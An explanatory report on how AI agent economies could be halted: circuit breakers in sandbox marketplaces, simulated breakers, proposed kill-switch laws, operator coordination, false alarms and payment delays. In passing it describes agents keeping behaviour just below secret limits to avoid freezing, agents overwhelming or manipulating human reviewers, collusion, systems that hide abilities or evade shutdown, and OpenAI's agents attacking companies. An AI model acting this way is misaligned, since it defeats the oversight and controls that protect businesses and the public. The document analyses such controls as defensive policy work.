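But the fish order would get stuck under either system. The fishing company's $15 payment to the courier is new to the payment network, even though it completes an old order. To let it through, the network would need an order number that passed from agent to agent with each payment. Agents could abuse that by attaching new purchases to old orders. To limit this, the network could forbid an agent to pay out more on an order during a halt than it has received for it. The fishing company has received $80, so it could pay the courier $15, but it couldn't use the order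 to buy a boat for thousands of dollars.

Letting orders finish also completes the faulty ones. Suppose a completed faulty order wastes $100 and delaying an honest order costs its owner $5. If *f* is the share of open orders that are faulty, letting them all finish is cheaper than delaying them all when 100*f* is less than 5(1 − *f*), or when fewer than about 4.8 per cent are faulty. Nobody is likely to know *f* in the first minutes of a halt, so it may be safer to stop everything briefly, check a sample of orders, and then decide whether to let the rest finish.

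### Restarting in stages

Restarting every agent at once can cause a second failure. Suppose 100,000 agents each send one request a minute to a facilitator that can handle 150,000 a minute. During a one-hour halt, the agents save up 6 million requests. When the halt ends, new requests again arrive at 100,000 a minute, so the facilitator can clear only 50,000 old ones a minute and needs two hours to catch up.

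The facilitator might never clear its backlog, because agents that wait too long for an answer often send the request again. If half of the new requests arrive twice, they fill the facilitator's whole capacity and the backlog stops shrinking. Something similar happened during Amazon's outage in October 2025.

Much of this is avoidable. An agent that requests a freight price every minute has no use for 60 old prices. If each agent kept only its latest request, the backlog would be 100,000 requests, and the facilitator would clear it in two minutes. Agents could also wait longer after each failed attempt, and randomize the wait, so that they don't all retry at once.

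The fault may also return after a restart. Gulf News advises businesses to check for unfinished transactions and scheduled work before restarting, and to agree beforehand on who can approve a restart. Some owners will still miss something, so it would be sensible to restart a small group of agents and watch them before adding more. The order also matters, because if the courier's agent started before the restaurant's, it would be ready when the delivery payment arrived.

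Restarting agents slowly prolongs the halt for those that restart last. If 5 per cent of agents restarted every 15 minutes, the last group would start four and three-quarter hours after the first. If the groups instead doubled in size, from 5 per cent to 10, 20 and 40, the remaining 25 per cent could start an hour after the first group. By then, however, a fault that the early checks missed could reach most of the agents again.

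## Could agents be drawn into a marketplace with a halt built in?

Restarting agents in small groups would be much easier in a market whose operator knew every participant, as stock exchange operators do. Some researchers want to build such a market for agents instead of looking for chokepoints in services designed for other purposes.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls such a market a sandbox economy and describes it by how easily money, goods and trouble can cross its boundary. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless somebody intervenes, agents will trade in the ordinary economy with hardly any boundary. A completely sealed market would keep a crash inside, but it would be useless because agents have to deal with people and businesses outside it. They therefore favour a partly sealed market.

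### Inside the market

Tomašev and colleagues developed the design further in *Distributional AGI Safety*. Each agent would have a registered identity tied to a legal owner and would reach outside data only through approved gateways. A person would check its payments, messages and code before they affected anything outside.

Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would also have to deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. If an agent could gain $500 by cheating and the overseer caught one cheat in four, the bond would have to exceed $2,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Honest owners would have to tie up the same amount. A bond can't stop an accident, but it gives owners a reason to test their agents.

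*Virtual Agent Economies* also suggests a separate currency for agents, which owners could exchange for ordinary money under supervision. This could be very useful for a halt because pausing the agents' currency, unlike pausing USDC, would affect only the market's participants. The operator could also stop only the exchange between the two currencies, which would keep stolen money in the market while ordinary trade continued. But owners who expected this would rush to convert their money first, as in the magnet effect.

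### A breaker with several steps

The proposed circuit breaker would watch for volatility, a rapid rise in the number of transactions, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, and agents creating new tools unusually fast. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives no numbers for any of these. Transaction counts alone would be a poor trigger, because self-payments can inflate them, as they did on x402.

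The mildest response would be to raise transaction costs or limit the request rate for the fastest agents or one part of the market. A flat fee of one cent would make agent A's tenth-of-a-cent purchase eleven times as expensive but add almost nothing to the price of a $40 report. The fee would therefore work better against a fault that spreads through cheap requests than against a theft. A percentage fee would add more to large payments.

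The strongest response would be to pause all non-essential activity, which may be necessary when no single agent is at fault. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) introduces a simulated marketplace for studying how sellers that each set prices sensibly can together cause a market to collapse. Slowing a few of the fastest sellers might not help much in such a collapse.

After a halt, the market could fully reopen once someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. This rule is safer than reopening on a timer while a fault is still spreading, but it sets no limit on how long a halt can last. The proposal also doesn't define "non-essential".

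*Virtual Agent Economies* describes how programs and human experts might share the classifying. Automated overseers would enforce simple rules and flag anything odd. A second set of programs could temporarily freeze accounts or payments while gathering evidence, and human experts would decide only the hardest cases. Such a system could stop trade within seconds, but after a new kind of fault, trade probably couldn't resume until the experts had reached a decision.

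Unlike a stock exchange, the market would keep its exact triggers secret and change them over time. Otherwise, agents could keep their trading just below the limit. Secrecy would also make it harder to sell just before a halt. But owners couldn't check whether the operator had followed its own rules or had halted trading to stop a competitor. The operator could give each trigger to an outside auditor in advance and publish it after the halt, though agents would learn something from each one published.

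### Testing a breaker in simulation

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a simpler breaker. Their program estimates the probability that each deal is harmful and temporarily freezes an agent when its running average exceeds a threshold. They tested five thresholds, five times each, on the same mix of seven agents. In the table, harm is the average estimated probability that an accepted deal was harmful, and welfare measures the value of the trade.

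| Threshold for freezing an agent | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

A threshold of 0.35 gave the least harm, but welfare was about a quarter lower than under the loosest settings. The strictest threshold gave the most harm and the least welfare, probably because typical deals scored about 0.3 and the breaker froze honest agents along with the rest.

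The simulation gives little support for raising transaction costs, the mildest step in the DeepMind proposal. When the tax on transactions rose from zero to 30 per cent, welfare fell by 47 per cent and harm increased slightly. But most of the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't react to the tax. Real agents might make fewer pointless requests if each one cost more, so this result is only weak evidence against raising costs.

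The paper's best-known figure needs even more caution. Aiersilan and Savitt report that strict rules cut welfare by 40.2 per cent without making trade safer. However, the market with strict rules had two more agents than the one without rules, one of them hostile, and harmful deals did more damage there. Since harm was equal in the two markets despite these differences, the rules might have helped.

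Two other scenarios are more worrying for the design. When four of the eight agents were hostile, the safety measures eventually locked agents out until all trade stopped. In the other scenario, three agents adjusted their behaviour to stay just below the limits. Harm rose to 0.353, compared with 0.300 in the market without rules, which supports keeping the triggers secret. That scenario also used the loosest threshold, 0.80, so a tighter one might have caught these agents. None of these tests involved pausing the whole market at once.

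### The leakage problem

The DeepMind group concedes that its design has what it calls a leakage problem. The market is valuable because agents can affect the outside world, but every channel that lets them do so can also let harm out. If A could buy freight prices but never send its owner the report, nobody would run it. Once the report leaves the market, a faulty instruction hidden in it could reach agents that the market's breaker doesn't cover.

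Human checks at the exits would quickly become expensive. If 10,000 agents each took one outside action an hour and each check took two minutes, the market would need about 333 reviewers on duty at all times. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate reviewers. The operator could check only large payments and unusual messages, but then more would get out unchecked.

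Dividing the market into sections would limit the damage from a leak. For instance, agents that run code could reach agents that hold data only through a monitored gateway. A halt could then close one gateway and leave trade within each section running. This would help with the fish order described earlier only if the restaurant, wholesaler, fishing company and courier were all on the same side of the closed gateway.

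Stopping an agent inside the market may also leave the tasks it passed to others still running. The proposal would therefore have the market track all such tasks so that an overseer could stop them too. This seems feasible within the market, but much harder once an agent has hired a program outside it.

### Why would anyone join?

An owner who joined the marketplace would accept checks, fees and the risk of being halted, while competitors outside avoided all three. Reid and colleagues call this kind of arrangement federated governance, in which organisations share an environment under agreed rules and each gives up some control. Safer agents may also cost more to run and respond more slowly. If buyers can't tell which agents are safe, they will choose the cheaper ones, and the safer agents may leave. The DeepMind group hopes that certified agents could charge higher prices, but admits that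 the risk of a complex task is hard to estimate beforehand.

Access to buyers would be the strongest commercial reason to join, but a new market has none. Sellers and buyers would each wait for the other to join first. A related difficulty, described in *Virtual Agent Economies*, is that no single company can decide how separate the agents' economy will be.

Better handling of disputes might attract the first members. A buyer who pays through x402 and receives useless data has little recourse. A market could hold the payment until a program had checked the goods, and its records would show who had promised what. Under the proposal, an AI judge would assess work that ordinary code can't, such as a translation, though a dishonest seller might deceive it. This service could be worth a fee on a $500 job, but not on A's tenth-of-a-cent purchases.

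Insurers could also give owners a reason to use a market with a halt, by refusing to cover agents that trade elsewhere or charging more to cover them. This would work well for businesses that already want cover, but an owner whose agent spends a few dollars a month has little to insure.

A market could also pay agents for good behaviour. *AgentCity* (2026) describes a treasury that subsidises agents with high reputations, partly from the deposits that misbehaving agents lose. At the highest reputation the subsidy would be 25 per cent of the basic reward for a task. The paper acknowledges that the treasury could therefore run short if fewer agents misbehaved.

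Law would be a much stronger inducement. Tomašev and colleagues mention that transactions with unregistered agents could be made illegal. Businesses would then have a reason to obey a halt, as stockbrokers do, because they could be penalized for dealing with an outsider. The law would have less effect on agents such as C, the translator on an office computer, if their customers were as willing as the agents to ignore it.

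These inducements would also make the operator powerful. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that powerful people, or even a group of agents, might capture the market's central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. Attracting more trade would make the halt more effective, but it would also increase the damage that whoever captured it could do.

### Amazon already has the buyers

Amazon's store shows that sellers will accept controls on their software when the customers are already there. Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, sellers who continue to sell accept that agents using Amazon's services must identify themselves as automated, follow its Agent Policy and stop using the services if Amazon asks.

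Amazon's Agent Policy requires agents to identify themselves by name in every web request and forbids them from imitating a person's typing or browsing, according to ConductAtlas, a site that records companies' terms. Amazon could use these labels to block one agent or all honestly labelled agents at once. PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline* links the rules to an earlier dispute over what Amazon called covert access by AI agents, so Amazon may have written them more to control its store than to stop a fault from spreading. eBay goes further and bars agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay has given permission, AI CERTs reports.

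Amazon's announcement includes no automatic trigger, time limit or procedure for restarting. It is also unclear which software counts as an agent. One seller who replied to the announcement uses a program to collect new orders and send tracking numbers back to Amazon. A halt that covered this program would delay goods that customers had already paid for. Even if Amazon defined agents clearly, its halt would cover only its own services, so a seller's agent could keep trading on other websites.

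### Spending limits that depend on tests

Other designs would limit what an agent can do before anything goes wrong. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026) proposes setting an agent's spending limit by how well it performs under pressure. One test checks whether it follows its instructions, another whether it accepts invented facts, and a third whether it responds to new evidence in ethical dilemmas. The lowest result determines the limit, so an agent that accepts invented facts can't make up for it by following instructions well.

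The results also count for less as they age. If a score fell by 1 per cent a day, an agent that scored 0.90 and needed 0.80 for its current limit would have to retake the test after about 12 days. Any change to the model would cancel its certificate immediately. This could catch a bad update before the updated agent spent anything, if the owner reported the update or the market could detect it.

Baxi offers mathematical proofs but no simulation or trial. The proof that owners would invest in safer agents assumes certified agents earn more, and Baxi accepts this may not hold in a new market. Another proof, that average safety never falls as the market grows, seems to be wrong. Suppose existing agents could lose $100 in total and have a safety score of 0.9. If a newcomer that could lose $10 joins with a score of 0.5, the average weighted by possible losses falls to about 0.86. The limit on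 each agent's losses doesn't depend on that proof and is more useful for containing a fault.

### What exists so far

In two more designs, the market enforces its own rules. *Institutional AI* (2026) found that enforcing rules while agents traded in a simulated market reduced collusion more than having no rules or only telling the agents not to collude. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a market that would quickly replace failed agents. This could undo a halt if the market treated paused agents as failed and replaced them with others that had the same fault.

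| Design | Status |
|---|---|
| Amazon's rules for agents | In force since March 2026, without an automatic breaker |
| Aiersilan and Savitt's breaker for single agents | Simulated, mostly with scripted agents |
| *Institutional AI*'s enforcement against collusion | Simulated |
| *Agent Bazaar* | A simulated market for studying failures |
| *AgentCity* | Experiments designed, but no AI model yet chosen for the first |
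| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | On paper |
| Baxi's spending limits | On paper, with proofs |
| The DeepMind group's partly sealed market and tiered breaker | On paper |

The DeepMind group suggests starting with narrow markets that are easy to control. A market in freight data might be suitable, because programs can check much of what sellers deliver and few agents would need to act outside the market. Its operator could rehearse halts with real customers and measure how many came back afterward.

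## Who could order a halt, and could rival operators act together?

The operator of a special marketplace could halt it because every member would have accepted its rules on joining. Most agents trade elsewhere, so halting their trades would need some other authority. Someone must have the power to order the halt, others must have a duty to obey, and someone must decide when it ends. In the American stock market, trading stops when the index hits a trigger, exchanges and licensed brokers must comply, and the two milder halts last 15 minutes.

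Governments already have powers that could stop some of the agents' trade. American officials used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, and the GENIUS Act requires stablecoin issuers to obey lawful orders to freeze identified accounts. These powers apply to one company or set of accounts at a time. No authority seems to have a clear power to stop agents' trade across card networks, facilitators, model providers and cloud hosts at once.

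### California's shutdown order

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis, written while SB 53 was still a bill, describes its shutdown provision as only a disclosure requirement, under which developers would not have to maintain the ability to shut a model down.

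Newsom returned to the idea after AI agents attacked several companies. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, he asked state agencies whether the law should require a "kill switch" for frontier models (the most capable models), with independent organisations checking regularly that it works. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links the order to growing public alarm.

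He released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. CalMatters reports that developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and that state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened.

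Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, adds that developers would have to plan with cloud companies how to stop training, disable agents and restrict access. Such planning would have helped in June, when Anthropic needed Amazon to revoke Fable 5 separately. However, according to the recommendations, models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

The proposed power would probably never apply to an ordinary fault among trading agents. California law sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in theft or damage from a single event. All the x402 payments that TRM Labs counted on three blockchains were worth less than $53 million, so even stealing all of them would fall far short. The new reporting deadlines would not help much either. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and 24 hours if a catastrophe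 was imminent. If the number of affected agents doubled every ten minutes, the fault would reach every agent long before the 24-hour deadline.

The recommendations need legislation to take effect. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July.

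Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports on a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a powerful model and sets penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. A company just above the threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum penalty would give it a strong financial reason to obey.

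The bill's triggers are more specific than California's. According to FindLaw, they include 10 or more deaths, over $100 million in damage, and a system that hides its abilities or evades a shutdown. Officials could verify deaths and damage fairly easily, but only after they had happened.

On 19 November, three other members of Congress outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Congress had not passed either bill by late November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that California's standard and the SAFE AI Act's both depend on judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found that AI companies' own safety frameworks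 also lack a clear threshold for an emergency response.

### Market-wide guardrails at the Bank of England

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, that many trading agents might respond to the same event in the same way and so deepen a market fall. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the Bank is considering guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents make them herd.

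Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do. She also discussed agents that shop for consumers, but the guardrails she described were for financial trading. They would cover an agent that trades shares but not agent A when it buys freight prices.

| Proposal | Who could order a halt | Who would have to obey | What would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's recommendations | State officials | Large AI developers | One developer's model |
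| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Developers above the revenue threshold | One developer's model |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not yet clear | Frontier developers | Dangerous models |
| Bank of England's guardrails | Undecided | Presumably the financial firms it supervises | Trading across a market |

The American proposals could stop a fault that came from one company's model. If the fault was an instruction passing between agents running on several companies' models, officials would need a separate order for each company and would have to show that each model was dangerous. That might be impossible if every model was working as designed.

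### What it costs to pause alone

Without an order, an operator that saw trouble would have to decide for itself whether to pause, and its rivals might stay open. Suppose two facilitators notice the same fault. Staying open costs a facilitator $30,000 in handling complaints. Pausing costs it $10,000 in lost fees, and if its rival stays open, sellers worth $50,000 also move to the rival for good. The table shows what the first facilitator gains or loses.

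| | Rival pauses | Rival stays open |
|---|---|---|
| First facilitator pauses | −$10,000 | −$60,000 |
| First facilitator stays open | +$20,000 | −$30,000 |

Both operators would be better off if they paused together than if neither did. But each does better by staying open, whatever the other does, so a promise to pause together would be hard to keep. A penalty of more than $30,000 for staying open would make pausing the better choice for each operator either way. FINRA's rules similarly deter stockbrokers, who risk their licences if they trade through a halt.

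The example leaves out the agents' owners, who might lose far more than $30,000. A facilitator that had to compensate them, or that feared for its reputation, would have a much stronger reason to pause.

In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) find a similar problem before any emergency begins. In their model, each company spends too little on preventing failures because part of the benefit goes to others. The shortfall is larger for companies whose failures could spread more damage. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that there are gaps that neither single organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close.

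### Rivals acting together

Competition law makes cooperation harder. In many countries it restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they supply or refuse certain customers, and a joint halt would temporarily do both. A court might well accept a short pause that protected the public. It would probably be more suspicious if the largest model providers agreed to cut off agents that also used a small competitor.

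U.S. stock exchanges are rivals too, but they coordinate pauses in individual stocks under a plan that the SEC approved. Operators of agent services could ask a regulator to approve a similar plan with published conditions and a short time limit. Until then, they could limit their cooperation to sharing warnings. Each could also decide on its own to pause whenever an independent body issues an alert, and announce that policy in advance. This would probably carry less legal risk than an agreement, but a rival could still ignore the alert.

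Past cases suggest that companies can act together within minutes or hours if they know whom to call. A conference call was enough to stop Chicago's futures trading in 2020, while BNB Chain lost time contacting its validators one by one. Tether and Circle froze large sums within hours of the October 2026 theft from Binance, but they were responding to a large victim that knew its losses. OpenAI and Hugging Face, however, were in contact for four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were the attackers.

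Breeden cited Ukraine's Power Banking programme, which began in 2022 to keep bank services going during blackouts, as a model for letting one bank take over another's basic functions. Because the programme keeps services running rather than halting them, it shows only that competing banks will prepare for an emergency together. If one provider's model were halted, a similar arrangement could let rivals temporarily serve the agents that can't safely stop.

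AI companies have nothing as definite. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. In September, several industry leaders endorsed a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. Both appeals concern how fast companies develop new models over months or years, and neither covers what a provider should do on the day its customers' agents malfunction.

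### False alarms and delay

Whoever decides on a halt will see only part of what is happening. Reid and colleagues warn that agents may communicate in ways people can't follow, and that the work of overseeing them may outgrow people's capacity to intervene. Waiting for more evidence reduces the risk of a false alarm but gives a real fault time to spread.

Suppose a monitor checks trade between agents once a minute. It raises an alarm in one check out of 1,000 when nothing is wrong, and in four out of five when a fault is spreading.

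| Rule for halting | False halts | Average time to catch a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| After one alarm | One every 17 hours | 1.25 minutes |
| After two alarms in a row | One every two years | 2.8 minutes |

The extra wait would avoid hundreds of false halts a year, and a fault that doubles every ten minutes would grow by only about 11 per cent in that time. But the calculation assumes that false alarms are independent of each other. A holiday sale might look like a fault for hours and set off one alarm after another. If the monitor instead waited 30 minutes for a person to investigate, the fault would grow eightfold.

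The decider should also be surer of a fault when a halt costs more. If a halt costs *C* and would prevent damage *D* from a real fault, it is worthwhile on average when the probability of a real fault exceeds *C*/*D*. With $20 million of damage at stake, a 15-minute halt that costs $1 million is justified above a probability of 5 per cent, and a day-long halt that costs $10 million is justified above 50 per cent. California's requirement of compelling evidence therefore suits a long shutdown of a model but is too strict for a brief pause.

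Nagaraj and Lee model circuit breakers as decisions made with incomplete information, and find a limit to detection that adding monitors cannot remove. Presumably this is because monitors can miss the same things, as they might if they all ran on the same AI model.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the probability that an irreversible disaster eventually happens is the same under every policy of monitoring and intervention, and depends only on how often the conditions for one arise. An annual chance of 1 per cent, for example, builds up to about 39 per cent over 50 years. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should reduce dependence on any single AI model beforehand.

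Spreading agents across model providers would make some halts harder. If most agents ran on one provider's model, that provider could pause most of them, but a fault in the model could also reach most of them. Using ten providers would limit the damage from one bad model, but ten companies would then have to coordinate a pause.

The conclusion about disasters also depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can intercept the irreversible action. Under that assumption, monitoring unsurprisingly doesn't help. For payments, however, people can choose how soon an action becomes irreversible.

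### Delaying payments instead

Under a mandatory delay, a payment would become final only after a fixed time, and the payer or an authority could cancel it before then. Some DeFi contracts already do this with withdrawals. Trade could continue during the delay, so nobody would have to decide whether to stop the whole market.

The table shows the share of faulty payments that somebody could still cancel if the fault were discovered after an hour. Agents make faulty payments at a constant rate in the second column and at a rate that doubles every ten minutes in the third.

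| Delay | Constant rate | Doubling every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8% | 30% |
| 10 minutes | 17% | 51% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | 89% |

A delay works better against a growing fault because most of the faulty payments are recent. It does nothing against a fault that goes unnoticed for weeks and stays small.

This protection would make honest agents wait. If each agent in the fish order waited for its payment to become final before paying the next one, a 30-minute delay on each payment would add an hour and a half to the order. Agent A expects its freight price in about a second, so even a five-minute wait might make the purchase pointless.

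The delay could apply only to payments of a dollar or more, which make up nearly all of x402's value on Base but only a minority of purchases. A thief might split a large payment into many small ones, so the rule would have to add up everything one address sent within the period. Even then, the thief could use several sellers' addresses, and a faulty instruction could travel through free messages or cheap requests.

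Payers can already cancel a signed USDC transfer before it goes through, but authorisations often expire within a couple of minutes, so sellers would have to accept longer ones to allow for a delay. If a facilitator held a payment back, the seller could submit it to the blockchain itself. A smart-contract wallet that released money only after the delay would be harder to bypass.

If only one facilitator delayed payments, it would lose sellers to faster rivals, just as it would if only it paused. This is the main argument for making delays mandatory. Delays would be useful only if somebody was watching for faults and had permission to cancel payments. A wrongly cancelled payment would leave an honest seller unpaid, though the buyer could send it again.

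### Automatic triggers or people?

An automatic trigger acts quickly and treats every company alike. It also protects whoever wrote the rule from pressure when a halt is due, since no official has to choose between a large company's objections and the public's safety. But it can respond only to what it measures, and agent economies have no accepted index comparable to the S&P 500.

People can recognise a danger that no rule covers, and can find out that an unusual burst of orders is only the result of a sale. But they are slow. In September, OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop a training run after an alert.

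A reasonable compromise would be to let a program start a short pause and require a person to extend it. If the person did nothing, trade would resume, so a false alarm at 3 a.m. would stop trade for minutes rather than hours. OpenAI's emergency rule has the opposite default, because staff are expected to pause unless they can show that the alert is false. That suits a laboratory, which can keep an experiment paused while it investigates, but it would be hard to justify in a market where thousands of businesses were waiting.

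### When somebody misuses the halt

Publishing the trigger for a halt would help attackers set it off deliberately. If the trigger was an unusual number of x402 payments, an attacker could set it off by paying himself. Jin and colleagues' count for Base comes to about 390,000 payments a day. By Ling and colleagues' estimate of the fees, faking that many payments would cost about $1,000, which the facilitators would pay. The attacker might be trying to close a competitor, or might have bet on prices that a halt would move.

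Requiring a majority of monitors to agree would make an attack harder. With five monitors, an attacker would have to fool three. But if only one could detect a certain kind of fault, the other four would outvote it. Nagaraj and Lee note this tension between resisting corrupted monitors and having monitors that detect different things.

An attacker could also steal the authority to order a halt, as critics of guardian keys in DeFi fear, or an official could abuse it. Governments have cut off the internet in ways that fit a pattern of targeting opponents, and the order against Fable 5 did not cover OpenAI's comparable models. California's recommendations provide for a court challenge, which is a useful check on a shutdown that lasts for weeks but would do little about a one-hour pause, which would end before a judge could review it.

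An automatic expiry would protect businesses better when halts are short. Deciding who may renew a halt is harder. Officials who order a halt may want to prolong it, because the public would blame them if the danger returned but would hardly notice the trade that a longer halt prevented. Each renewal could require approval from a second body, which would first hear from the businesses that the halt had closed.
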